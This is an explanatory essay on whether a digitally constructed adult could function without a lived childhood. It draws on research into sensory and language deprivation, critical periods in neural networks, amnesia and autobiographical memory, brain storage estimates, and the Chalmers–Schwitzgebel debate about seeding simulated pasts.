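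In 1993 the language researcher Rachel Mayberry compared 36 deaf adults who used American Sign Language. Twenty-seven were born deaf and learned it as their first language, starting at ages from infancy to late childhood. The other nine were born hearing, learned English, lost their hearing in late childhood and then learned to sign. Mayberry asked everyone to recall long, complicated signed sentences. Among those born deaf, people who had started later did worse. The nine who already knew English did better than people born deaf who had started signing at the same age.

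Age alone can't explain that difference. Early practice with one language, even a spoken one, seems to prepare a brain for another. The result casts doubt on Alexander's more hopeful suggestion, because the late first-language learners came close to having no earlier language, and they could no longer fully learn one the way infants do. But they had spent years seeing, moving and gesturing, and their brains may have put the areas that usually handle language to other uses. A constructed adult would have an adult's cells without any of those years, which has never been true of a human being.

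Project Prakash, which the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha founded in India, gives sight to children who were born blind, mostly by removing cataracts. In 2011 Richard Held, Sinha and others reported on five of them, aged 8 to 17, soon after surgery. Each child felt or looked at a toy block and then picked it out from a pair. The children were right 98 percent of the time when they used only touch and 92 percent when they used only sight, so they could see the shapes well enough. When they felt a block and then had to choose by sight, they scored 58 percent, not much better than guessing. Retests showed large improvements, in one case after only five days and without training.

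In a second study from the project, Tapan Gandhi and colleagues showed nine newly sighted children two well-known drawings in which lines of equal length appear unequal. The children saw the illusions within two days of surgery, without needing practice. Many people had assumed that such illusions come from years of looking at corners and receding roads. The ability to see fine detail, however, usually stays well below normal even after years of sight. So lacking vision in childhood does lasting damage to some visual abilities, delays others by a few days and leaves some unaffected.

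The Bucharest Early Intervention Project has the strongest design of the three because it was a randomised trial. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues worked with 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months who lived in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children. They randomly assigned half to foster families and left the other half in usual care. At three and a half, the fostered children averaged 86 on a test of mental development, and the others averaged 77. Children from the same city who had always lived with their families averaged 103. By then, about half of the fostered children were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with fewer than one in five of those in usual care.

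Children placed with a foster family before 18 months averaged 94 on the test, while those placed after 30 months averaged 80. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers randomly chose which children would be fostered, but not the age at which each was placed. By the time of the test, the children placed early had also spent less time in an institution and more with a family, so this comparison can't separate the effects of age and experience either.

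### Consciousness in steps

Farisco, Evers and Changeux extend this picture from skills to consciousness. Through the selection of synapses, they write, every person's history becomes part of the brain's hardware, and they argue that subjective experience arises from a long exchange between the brain and its surroundings. They see human consciousness as developing in steps:

- A fetus at 25 to 30 weeks may have minimal consciousness, including pain.
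- A newborn shows emotions and can tell its own touch from someone else's.
- By the end of the second year, children recognise themselves in a mirror and begin to remember particular events.
- Between three and five, they come to understand that other people have thoughts of their own.

In this scheme, a newborn is already conscious. Growing up adds the kind of consciousness Ruth seems to have, with a self she can think and talk about.

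Farisco and colleagues are more cautious about artificial systems than this account might suggest. They rule out replicating human consciousness with current technology. They think existing systems might reach the minimal level and perhaps show some features of the next, but not self-consciousness, partly because these systems lack a long development like the human one. They don't rule out other forms of consciousness, or machines that one day develop through learning, and they mention Turing's child machine as a precedent. They also say that features that accompany consciousness in human brains may not be necessary for it elsewhere.

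Their account explains how humans come to have an adult's consciousness. It doesn't argue that a brain with the same connections would lack that consciousness if it got them in some other way. One of their principles is that different patterns of connections can support the same abilities, which is why two people with different childhoods can both read. If so, there is no single correct wiring that Ruth's makers have to find.

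### Animals that start nearly ready

Human children are unusually helpless. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning* that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. Some inborn abilities are quite elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most of what animals do comes from their genes rather than from clever learning.

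The genes can't contain a wiring diagram, however, at least in large brains. Zador takes the human brain to have about $10^{11}$ neurons with a thousand connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so the full list needs

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, which makes it some 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome must instead contain rules for growing connections, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours".

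In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to stand in for the genome by predicting the strength of each connection from labels on the two neurons it joined. They used its predictions to build a new large network, trained that one a little, fitted the small network to it again, and repeated the cycle many times. After this, a large network built from the small one's predictions recognised 94 percent of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 percent for a random network and about 98 percent for a fully trained one.

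The networks that start out competent in this experiment get their ability from the training of their predecessors, much as a spider gets its skill from the survival of its ancestors. Their competence was also narrow, and the head start became a slight handicap when Shuvaev and colleagues switched from digits to pictures of clothes. A more recent study of a different kind of network, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), also found that networks built from heavily compressed wiring rules could perform as well as directly trained ones.

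Zador says that humans may spend more time learning than any other animal, and that inborn circuits often provide a framework that experience fills in. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Ruth could in principle get her balance and her interest in faces from a genome's worth of rules, but not her English or her knowledge of what her brother looks like.

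But her makers don't have to pass her through one. The $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits come to about 460 terabytes, which fits on a few dozen hard drives. Storing the strength of each connection, and any chemistry that turned out to matter, would take more space. Every human has to grow an adult brain because evolution had no way to hand down a finished one, but her makers can copy a finished one as a file.

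### Critical periods in artificial networks

A simulated brain could leave out critical periods if they come from a biological timetable, but not if every system that learns must have them. Artificial networks are a useful test of which is true because they have no hormones or protein nets.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs, but blurred the photographs at first, as a cataract would. However long the blur lasted, the network then got 160 passes through the sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was as much as three times normal. Turning the pictures upside down for a while did no lasting harm. Replacing them with random noise, which Achille and colleagues compare with dark-rearing, did less harm than blurring them. The network was better able to learn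 after seeing nothing meaningful than after learning from images without fine detail. That gives some support to Alexander's idea that a brain without experience might still be able to develop as an infant's does.

The damage turned out to be largely reversible. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect, then found that the gap almost disappeared when the learning rate was reset to its starting value at the end of the blurred phase. The learning rate controls how much a network changes after each batch of examples, and it normally shrinks as training goes on. Resetting it helped less when only some kinds of object had been blurred. Achille and colleagues had seen a critical period even with a constant learning rate, so the shrinking rate can't be the whole cause.

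Language models give a different result again. Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on German or Finnish and then on English, and compared them with models that got both languages from the beginning. In people, an early start on a second language helps. The models that started English late did at least as well as the others, even after 48 passes through the first language. They also forgot that first language almost completely, which adults who emigrate do not. To imitate the human pattern, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the settings learned for the first language:

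$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{second language}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the total error minimized in training, $\mathcal{R}$ measures how far the important connections have moved, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $\mathcal{R}$ gets. With a large enough $\lambda$, the models kept more of their first language and learned the second one badly. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that successful learning doesn't inevitably produce a critical period. They consider their results only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate.

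The newest study of this kind suggests that early training can leave traces that scores alone don't show. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) imitated the experience of children who are adopted into another country and forget their first language. The researchers trained speech recognition models on German, for example, then switched abruptly to French. The models soon lost their German, and their French became as good as that of models trained only on French, at 93.6 percent against 93.7. Yet when trained on German again, they needed 14 percent fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. The traces were in the lowest layers, which handle raw sound, and swapping those layers with another model's removed much of the advantage.

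Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate from falling, so the traces can't come from a network that had stopped changing. Their explanation is that later learning builds on the early layers, so changing those layers disturbs everything above them. They think this should be the default explanation for such effects in people too, though they don't rule out a role for biology. Their late learners did catch up fully in the second language, which agrees with what Constantinescu and colleagues found.

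Other recent work also treats plasticity as something an engineer can manage. In simulated walking and running tasks, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the loss of plasticity, a network's ability to adapt, is most pronounced very early in training, and that periodic resets eventually make the loss between one reset and the next negligible. Networks also lose less plasticity when their surroundings change gradually, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026)

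None of this work imitates the deaf adults whom Mayberry tested. That would require training a model for a long time on a world without language before introducing a language, which is why Constantinescu and colleagues left it out of their study. The experiments do show that a learning system can have critical periods, lack them or recover from them, depending on settings its makers control.

### An untrained brain and a finished one

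In the deprivation studies, Mayberry, Sinha and the Bucharest team found that brains that grew without some of the usual inputs didn't become ordinary adult brains. Ruth's makers would give her an ordinary adult brain from the start, including every connection that a childhood would have left. Nobody in these studies had such a brain, so the studies can't show that it would fail.

Alexander's phrase "atom by atom" makes this easy to overlook. If someone copied a living adult atom by atom, the copy would include the synapses that hold that adult's English, so there would be no reason to expect limited speech. The person she describes has an adult's brain "devoid of earlier language processing", and so is an adult only in the size and age of their tissue. Her predictions for that person are reasonable, but they don't apply to Ruth.

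Some indirect evidence suggests that a digital mind could start as an adult. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and memories and skills usually return when the patient is warmed up again. The brain's structure apparently preserved them without continuing activity, though that structure had grown in the normal way. The fruit fly models are a much simpler case, since they run an adult's wiring without first simulating a larva. Trained networks are the clearest case, because anybody can load a finished network onto a new machine and it works at once.

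Transferring part of a brain or model is harder than transferring the whole. When Plantinga and colleagues exchanged layers between two speech models, they had to retrain the joins for 2,000 steps, because each model had arranged its information in its own way. If brains also differ in their wiring while doing the same things, a maker who combines one woman's hearing with another's vocabulary will face the same problem on a far larger scale, which copying a whole brain would avoid. The experiments also suggest that errors in the lowest levels would do the most damage. An error in how Ruth hears vowels would affect everything built on them, while she could probably correct a wrong idea about a neighbour within a day.

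The evidence does rule out the newly made adult, familiar from films, who opens its eyes and starts talking. A full-sized brain that hadn't been trained, and whose connections hadn't been copied from elsewhere, would have some reflexes, some basic emotions and perhaps an interest in faces. It would have no language, and findings from the Prakash children suggest that it wouldn't at first connect what it saw with what it touched. Its makers could raise its plasticity to an infant's level and start teaching it, but it would then be going through a childhood in an adult's body.

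## How much memory and familiarity an adult needs

Ruth's makers would spare her an infancy by loading a brain that can already see and speak, but they could still leave a good deal out. Each invented memory takes work and may clash with the others, so they have a reason to load as few as they can. How many she needs depends on what they want her to be. A sentient being, one that has experiences of some kind, may need very little memory. Getting through an ordinary adult day takes more, but someone could do that for years without a life story, meaning a past they look back on as their own.

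Disease and injury have removed particular kinds of memory from people and left the rest, but nobody has built a person with only part of an adult's memory.

### Conscious without a past

In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. The operation took out much of his hippocampus, which the brain uses to record events. Molaison, known to psychologists as H.M., was 27. He lived another 55 years, held conversations and scored above average on intelligence tests, but he forgot new acquaintances within minutes. Kent Cochrane (K.C.) damaged his brain in a motorcycle accident in 1981. Afterwards he couldn't recall a single event from his life, though he still knew many facts about it. The musician Clive Wearing lost his episodic memory to a brain infection in 1985, but his general knowledge remained largely unaffected, according to *Is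 episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*.

All three men were plainly conscious. Wearing, however, kept doubting that he had been conscious a few minutes earlier, and repeatedly wrote in his diary that he was now awake. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment'* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three new patients with the same experience. The patients had severe amnesia after inflammation of the hippocampus on both sides. One said it was "as if I was here without being here." Yet all three patients were awake, answered questions and could describe what was happening around them.

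Servais and colleagues suggest that these patients can't connect each moment to the one just before it, so every moment feels like a new beginning. This fits a theory that the brain uses memory to construct conscious experience as it happens, as well as to store it afterwards. They offer the explanation only as a hypothesis, because most people with severe amnesia don't report such awakenings.

If they are right, an ordinary stream of consciousness requires a working memory of the last few moments, but no memory of last year. Ruth's program would begin to build that working memory as soon as it ran. If no memories of yesterday were loaded, Ruth might also feel that she had just become conscious for the first time, and she would be correct. But the feeling should pass, because she could retain what happened next.

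These patients had all grown up normally before they lost their memories, so their cases show that consciousness can continue without a remembered past, but not that it could have developed without one.

### Growing up without remembering it

A better test comes from people whose memory failed before they grew up. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with developmental amnesia, a severe memory disorder that follows early damage to the hippocampus. One was injured at birth and another at nine. Accounts differ on whether the third, Jon, was injured at birth or at four. All three went to ordinary schools and reached low-average to average levels in language, literacy and factual knowledge, but couldn't reliably remember what had happened to them that day.

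Later work confirmed the pattern in a larger group. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, summarise a study of 18 patients whose average IQ was 95. Their average score on a comparable memory scale was 61, against 108 for a matched group. If scores on that scale are spread like IQ scores, fewer than one person in 200 would score 61 or lower. The patients' vocabulary was very good, and they had learned to walk and talk at the usual ages.

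Elward and Vargha-Khadem also describe a visit from Jon, who often travels to their laboratory by underground train. The station lift was broken that day and he had to climb 171 steps, but when he arrived he said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had no memory of the journey, so he worked out an answer from what he knew about such journeys. If Ruth had general knowledge but no memories of particular events, she could answer many questions about her past in the same way.

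The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed that general knowledge can form without episodic memory, the memory of particular events, while episodic memory depends on general knowledge. Jon's case fits this proposal better than it fits a common account in which a fact begins as part of a remembered event. On that account, a student learns that frogs have three-chambered hearts by remembering a biology lesson, and over the years the lesson fades and the fact remains. If this were the only way to learn facts, children with developmental amnesia should find it as hard to learn words as to remember birthday parties.

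What remains of the hippocampus may still contribute to these patients' general knowledge. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* argues that the hippocampus matters for general knowledge too, and reports that its volume in the three original patients was 43 to 61 percent of normal. Losing around 40 percent of the volume may mean losing nearly all the neurons, but Jon seems to have some working tissue. When researchers reminded him of events from his life during a brain scan, his hippocampus was more active for the few he remembered than for those he only knew about.

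Jon had a childhood, so none of this shows that a mind can do without one. People talked to him for years, and he stayed at school until he was 18. But his childhood left him few memories of it, even though it gave him language and knowledge. Makers who loaded language and knowledge into a digital mind wouldn't also have to load memories of a childhood to make the language and knowledge work.

Jon's adult life is harder than his vocabulary would suggest. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes him at 28, working as a gardener's assistant despite the difficulty his memory causes him. Children with his condition, developmental amnesia, lose their belongings, get lost and can't become as independent as others their age, according to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*. These patients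 struggle mainly because they can't remember things like this morning's instructions, so their difficulties don't show that Ruth needs memories of school to hold down a job. Ruth's makers could give her a healthy hippocampus, so that she remembered what happened after she woke, without giving her memories of any earlier events.

### Healthy adults who can't relive their past

Some adults have never been able to relive events from their own past, though they have no brain injury or illness that would explain it. This condition is called severely deficient autobiographical memory. *Living in the third person*, from the University of Toronto, describes the first study of it, which tested three middle-aged people with professional careers. They learned and recalled information normally and recognised pictures as well as anyone. But the electrical signals that usually accompany conscious recollection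 were much weaker in them, and they could report very little about their earlier lives.

Conti, Teghil and colleagues (2023), in *Lifelong impairment in episodic re-experiencing*, add D.R., a woman of 53 with a master's degree, an active social life and a job she does without help. In a standard test in which people hear a list of 15 words five times, she recalled 11 of them after a delay, a good score. To measure how well she relived her own past, Conti and colleagues asked her to describe one event from each of five periods of her life. They divided what she said into details of the event itself, such as who was there or what the weather was like, and everything else, such as general facts and repetitions. The measure was

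$$\text{re-experiencing} = \frac{\text{details of the event}}{\text{all details}}$$

Dividing by the total keeps people from scoring well just by talking more. D.R. showed a deficit in reliving events compared with seven women of similar age and education. She said she finds events by starting with a period of her life and narrowing down, or by jumping from one fact to another.

*Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, 2026) describes the newest case, a 60-year-old military veteran who knew his past mostly from what family and friends had told him. He still scored 95 out of 100 on a general cognitive test and had no trouble functioning. A scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet under his right eye socket, and he had no memory of how it got there.

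These are only five people, and those who volunteer for a study may be coping better than others with the same condition. They have also had a lifetime to develop substitutes. Still, they are good evidence that an adult can work, study and keep friends with almost no episodic memory of earlier life. The difficulties are mostly social and emotional. D.R. is frustrated when a friend is astonished that she has forgotten a trip they took together. Many people who can't form mental images also remember little of their lives, and *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia* links this to considerable distress. One of them had almost no memory of a wedding or of the births of the couple's children.

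General knowledge is much harder to do without than memories of events. People with semantic dementia gradually lose the meanings of words and objects, along with many personal memories. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* reports that most studies find memories of the recent past relatively well preserved and those of the distant past impaired. But remembering an exam is little use to someone who no longer knows what an exam is. Alexander's constructed adult would be much worse off than D.R. because it would lack language and social knowledge as well as memories of events.

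### The years nobody remembers

Everyone has a gap like D.R.'s at the beginning of life. Most adults remember nothing from before about age three and little from the next few years. Psychologists call this infantile or childhood amnesia. Yet people learn to walk and talk during those years. *When the brain, but not the person, remembers* notes that infants take in a vast amount of general knowledge, while their early memories of events fade faster than those of older children. It places the start of lasting event memories between the ages of three and seven.

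Psychologists disagree about when episodic memory begins. *Development in the Organization of Episodic Memories in Middle Childhood and Adolescence* lists theorists who place it between the ages of four and six, others who place it at three or two, and one who places it before birth. They disagree partly about what counts as episodic memory. Children of two can recall events from their own past, as *Synthesizing the temporal self* points out, but they may not yet think of themselves as the same person across time.

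Memories of infancy may also be less completely lost than they seem. In 2025 Tristan Yates and colleagues scanned 26 infants aged from four months to two years as they looked at pictures. The hippocampus was more active when infants first saw pictures that they later seemed to recognise, mainly in those over a year old, so infants have some ability to store such memories by then. In 2018 Paul Frankland's group trained infant mice to fear a place. Once the mice were adults, the group reactivated the cells that had been active during that learning, and the mice behaved as if they remembered. Nobody has shown that human adults keep traces of this kind. If they do, a whole-brain scan would copy the traces, but someone building a digital mind from a template could leave them out, since ordinary adults can't use them.

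Adults use the effects of their earliest years without remembering them. Many of the fostered children in the Bucharest trial were under two when they left their institutions, and will probably never remember the move that helped them. Ruth likewise needs an accent, a way of walking and some expectation of how people will treat her, but she doesn't need to remember acquiring them, and a clear memory of her first birthday would make her less like a normal adult.

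Later years need more scenes. Older people recall unusually many events from between the ages of 10 and 30, which psychologists call the reminiscence bump. *What effort is required in retrieving self-defining memories?* links the bump to the period when people settle who they are, through first relationships, first jobs and so on. Ruth is 30, so a maker who wanted to load only a few scenes could take most of them from her teens and twenties.

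### When home feels wrong

Familiarity can survive when recollection is nearly gone. PsyPost's *Developmental amnesia* (2023) describes an eight-year-old with the condition, Patient H, who watched four educational videos six times each. He took a test after each viewing, with open questions for two of the videos and multiple-choice questions for the other two. He got 6 of 20 right on the open questions and 18 of 20 on the multiple-choice ones, where he matched children without amnesia. Guessing would explain only part of that score, so he apparently chose the answers that felt familiar.

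Ruth could have the opposite problem if her makers gave her a complete list of facts about her home and family but nothing else. She would know her address, the number of stairs and the colour of her brother's eyes, but the house would feel like one she had read about.

The Capgras delusion gives an idea of how disturbing this could be. People with this condition believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. They often say that the double looks exactly like their husband or father, but the person feels wrong. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that such patients recognise a face without the emotional response that normally goes with it. Seven years later Ellis, Young and two colleagues tested five patients by measuring how much their skin sweated when they looked at photographs. The five patients didn't respond more strongly to familiar faces than to strangers,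 as other people do.

In another case from 1997, William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran described a young man who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but accepted them on the telephone. He seems to have kept his normal response to their voices. A maker would therefore have to get familiarity right for each sense separately. Otherwise, Ruth could recognize her brother's voice on the telephone but take him for a stranger who resembled him when they met.

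Missing warmth doesn't always produce a delusion. Some people with damage to the front of the brain also fail to respond to familiar faces, and they don't accuse anyone of being an impostor. Max Coltheart and others therefore think that the delusion takes a second fault, in the ability to reject an implausible idea. If Ruth's reasoning were sound, she would probably decide that she was ill, or that she had grown apart from her brother. (Somebody in her position might also consider that her makers had forgotten something, and would be the first person for whom this was a sensible explanation.)

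The simplest remedy is for her to live there for a while. People become familiar with new things quickly. In 1973 Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 photographs for about five seconds each, and when he later paired old pictures with new ones, they picked the old one 83 percent of the time. Half of those choices would be right by chance, so this corresponds to recognising about 6,600 of them. The whole set takes

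$$10{,}000 \times 5 \text{ seconds} \approx 14 \text{ hours}$$

to view. Ruth's makers could show her 10,000 views of her town in less than a day of subjective time and then load her with the result. If she experienced the pictures as she saw them, she would have lived through a very short and very dull substitute for a past. But recognising a face from a photograph isn't the same as being fond of it. Her makers would have to write the warmth separately or copy it from someone who had it.

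They could also produce too much familiarity. In a rare condition called hyperfamiliarity for faces, patients feel they have met strangers before. If Ruth had that fault, she would nod to everyone she passed on her way to work, thinking she knew them.

### Planning without remembering

Tulving thought episodic memory did more than store past events, such as old exams. Hoerl and McCormack (2024) argue in *The history of episodic memory* that he always took its defining feature to be a particular awareness of oneself in time, which he called autonoetic awareness. He thought people also need this awareness to imagine their own futures. When Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said his mind was blank, and that the blankness was the same as when he tried to think about the day before.

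A group led by Demis Hassabis found something similar in 2007. They asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus to imagine scenes such as lying on a beach, and four of them produced only fragments. If people imagine scenes by drawing on remembered events, a Ruth who had no such memories might be unable to picture tomorrow.

But *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that K.C. understood what time is, could place himself in relation to his past and future, had typical attitudes towards both, and could make decisions with the future in mind. In WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014), Craver says that questions once thought closed are "now wide open."

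Some of this evidence comes from choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. Psychologists often describe such choices with the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $V$ is what a reward of amount $A$ is worth to someone who has to wait $D$ days for it, and $k$ is that person's impatience. With $k = 0.01$, a promise of $100 in a hundred days is worth $50 today. People who couldn't conceive of their own future should have no reason to wait at all. In fact, people with hippocampal amnesia discount future rewards about as much as healthy people do. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* adds one difference. When researchers prompt people to imagine spending the money, healthy people become more patient and amnesic patients don't. So a vivid picture of the future helps people wait, but they can also weigh it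 up from what they know.

Imagining may not require remembered events either. In 2010 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues gave Jon the same kind of task as the five patients, and he described imagined and future scenes about as richly as healthy people. Those who failed may have lost the ability to assemble a scene rather than lacked old scenes to draw on. However, the Toronto team reports that the adults with lifelong poor memory can't mentally project themselves through time, though they keep their jobs. I would expect Ruth to plan her week competently without a loaded past, but she might have trouble looking forward to it.

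### A life story made of facts

To have a life story, a person needs a diachronic sense of self. Bollier (2023) uses this term in *Master Narratives, Self-Simulation, and the Healing of the Self* for a sense of a specific personal past, the anticipation of a specific personal future, and a sense of being present throughout. Knowing facts about one's life can supply part of this sense. Valentine, an 18-year-old with developmental amnesia whom Elward and Vargha-Khadem also discuss, recalled fewer events than others her age but did as well as they did on personal facts, such as teachers' names.

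Amnesia affects facts tied to particular occasions more than general facts about oneself. When Matthew Grilli and Mieke Verfaellie asked adults with amnesia to describe themselves in "I am" statements and elaborate on them, the patients gave as many general facts, such as "I have a son," as other people did, but fewer facts such as "I was in New York in September." People with amnesia can still join facts into a story, even when they can't supply vivid details from memory, according to *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* (2017).

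One patient's case comes close to a test of a life story made entirely of loaded facts. *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations* (Klein, 2013) describes a man who lost most of his past to an illness and then relearned it from other people, with correct times and places. He could form new memories reasonably well. He knew that the relearned past was his, but it felt like stories other people had told him. R.B., the engineer whose childhood scenes felt like someone else's, similarly told Klein that he owned the fact of having a degree from MIT, but that the scenes of studying there didn't feel like his.

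Some researchers would still doubt that Ruth could have a proper self. In *Memory and Self*, Markowitsch (2013) sees the self and episodic memory as developing together, which depends on proper growth and a social environment. In *The Author, Not the Tale*, Rau (2016) argues that the self is the brain system that produces memories and stories about oneself, rather than the memories and stories themselves. R.B. and the man who relearned his life fit Rau's view better, since both still had a self that could find its own past strange. Markowitsch could answer that these selves had developed in the ordinary way before the patients' memory problems began. Cases like theirs can't rule that out, because every such patient had an ordinary development first.

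Facts alone would therefore give Ruth an autobiography that she believed but couldn't feel. If her makers want her to look back on the exam as something that happened to her, they have to load some scenes and the sense that the memories are hers. No experiment has shown how many scenes she would need. It might be fewer than her makers expect, particularly if they can produce some memories only when needed.

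### 125 megabytes or 59 terabytes

The storage Ruth's background would take depends on what one measures. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people retain from experience. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took tests sensitive enough to detect even vague memories. If someone who has seen the material can settle a question with two equally likely answers, and someone who hasn't can only guess, the difference is one bit. Landauer found that people gained roughly two bits a second, whatever the material. For someone who is awake 16 hours a day, thirty years of this gives

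$$2 \times 57{,}600 \times 365 \times 30 \approx 1.3 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

before forgetting. Landauer's estimate for a mature adult, after allowing for forgetting and checking the figure in other ways, was about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

The other measure starts from the brain. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues reconstructed a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus and looked at pairs of synapses that connected the same two cells at nearly the same place. Each pair should have had the same history, and the two synapses were almost exactly the same size. From this the researchers worked out that synapses could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, which corresponds to $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits each. If that also holds for the roughly $10^{14}$ synapses of a human brain, their strengths amount to

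$$10^{14} \times 4.7 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits} \approx 59 \text{ terabytes}$$

That is about 470,000 times Landauer's figure, and it covers only the connection strengths. Listing which neurons connect to which would take about another 460 terabytes, based on Zador's numbers.

Both estimates could be right. Landauer measured what people can show they have learned, while the synapse count gives the capacity of the synapses that store it. Much of that capacity goes to seeing, moving and other functions, and a brain may store one memory across many synapses. Landauer knew the brain had far more capacity than his estimate required, and he speculated that it used the surplus for things nobody yet knew how to make computers do.

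A maker who scans a woman's brain needs the larger figure, because the scan doesn't separate her memories from her eyesight. A maker with a working template has already stored all that once, and needs only what makes each person different. Landauer's billion bits are a generous allowance for this, since they include vocabulary and other knowledge that Ruth shares with her neighbours. For a town of a million people, one template and a million backgrounds come to

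$$59 \text{ TB} + 10^6 \times 125 \text{ MB} = 184 \text{ TB}$$

Storing a million separate brains would take 59 million terabytes for the synaptic strengths alone.

The saving depends on the maker being able to write each background into the template's synapses, which nobody yet knows how to do.

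## Whether a past can be written without anyone living it

Ruth's makers need to come up with a background before they can write it into her synapses. Her teacher has to be someone who could have existed, and her brother has to remember the same kitchen she does. Seeding means writing such memories and records directly into a simulation's starting state, instead of simulating the events they report. Two philosophers have recently disagreed about whether anyone could produce a false past like that of Russell's five-minute-old world. Both came to the question from the simulation hypothesis, the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

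### Where false memories come from

Chalmers takes the simulation hypothesis seriously but doesn't find it very alarming. He argues that if our whole universe is simulated, most of our beliefs are still true, because tables and trees exist in the simulation. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, objects that the simulation might be small. It might contain a single city with a false screen at its edge, and people who crossed it would vanish, then return with false memories of a trip. Or it might have started on 1 April 2024 with fossils, old buildings and memories in place, in which case, he writes, "we would never have been children."

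Chalmers (2024) argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that even fake memories have to be generated somehow. We have detailed memories of the people and places we care about, along with photographs and letters. The obvious way to generate all this is to simulate those people and places, which would turn a small simulation into a large one.

Chalmers gives the example of a long Zoom conversation he remembers having with Schwitzgebel yesterday, with himself in New York and Schwitzgebel in California. If only New York exists, Chalmers's half of the conversation really took place, but something had to produce the other half. He thinks he would soon notice a crude model, so it would take something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. The same is true of everyone else whom New Yorkers remember talking to at length. Those people mention friends of their own, who also appear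 on video, so the makers would soon be simulating billions of people.

Chalmers considers several ways to get by with less:

- Stock images, actors or deepfakes could supply the material. He finds it hard to see how these would produce the vivid memories people have of their families.
- The makers could simulate close family in detail, their friends more roughly, and everyone else as pictures and statistics. It is unclear to him how a detailed sister would get along with a sketchy friend.
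- Language models could stand in for people. Schwitzgebel once helped build a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett whose short answers some people couldn't tell from the real ones. Chalmers replies that a really convincing stand-in would itself be a high-grade simulation.
- The makers could control minds directly, adjusting people's memories or reasoning whenever they were about to notice a fault. Chalmers treats this as a separate worry, since someone could in principle do it to people outside a simulation too.

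He concedes that someone who is just waking up, with only a vague sense of having lived a life, might be in a tiny simulation that stops as soon as she goes through her memories, and that we perhaps can't always rule this out. But he doesn't think this could work for even one ordinary day, with its many memories and conversations.

Ruth has to get through many such days. But the Zoom case is harder in one respect, because Chalmers was really there and the other side of the conversation had to respond to whatever he chose to say. When Ruth remembers an argument with her teacher, neither of them was actually there, so the makers can write both sides at once and need only make the replies fit.

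### The Seeding Challenge

Schwitzgebel replied on his blog, The Splintered Mind, on 18 December 2024. He applied Chalmers's argument to simulations with a short past and named the problem the Seeding Challenge. He proposed fixing some memories first, constraining the rest to match them, and then checking the result and repairing it. He compared this to terrain generation in computer games. A game can produce a valley with a river in it without simulating the ice that would have carved the valley, because its rules make each new piece of land fit the pieces beside it.

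For Ruth, the makers might first decide that she failed the exam at fourteen. It follows that she repeated a year of maths, that the others in that class were younger than she was, and that her brother remembers a bad summer. A program then fills in the brother's memories within those limits. When it checks them, it finds that he remembers her winning a maths prize in the same month. It changes the prize to one for another subject and checks again.

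Schwitzgebel also suggests that makers interested only in people as they are now may not want to run millions or billions of years of simulated history. They could generate plausible enough records and memories instead. Chalmers had argued that a simulation run from a few simple laws is simpler, but Schwitzgebel points out that it contains far more objects, people and events. He doubts that anyone can say with confidence whether a long past takes more resources than a well-organised start date.

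The comparison is easier for a town than for a universe. Let $r$ be the cost of running the town for a day, $T$ the number of days of past that the makers skip, and $S$ the cost of seeding. Seeding is cheaper when

$$S < rT$$

Thirty years is about 10,950 days, so a seeding process that used as much computing as running the town for a thousand days would still save more than 90 percent of the computing needed to run all thirty years. But makers who need many towns can raise one and copy it, so they only need to run those years once. Seeding saves the most computing when somebody wants a single town, or wants every town to have a different past.

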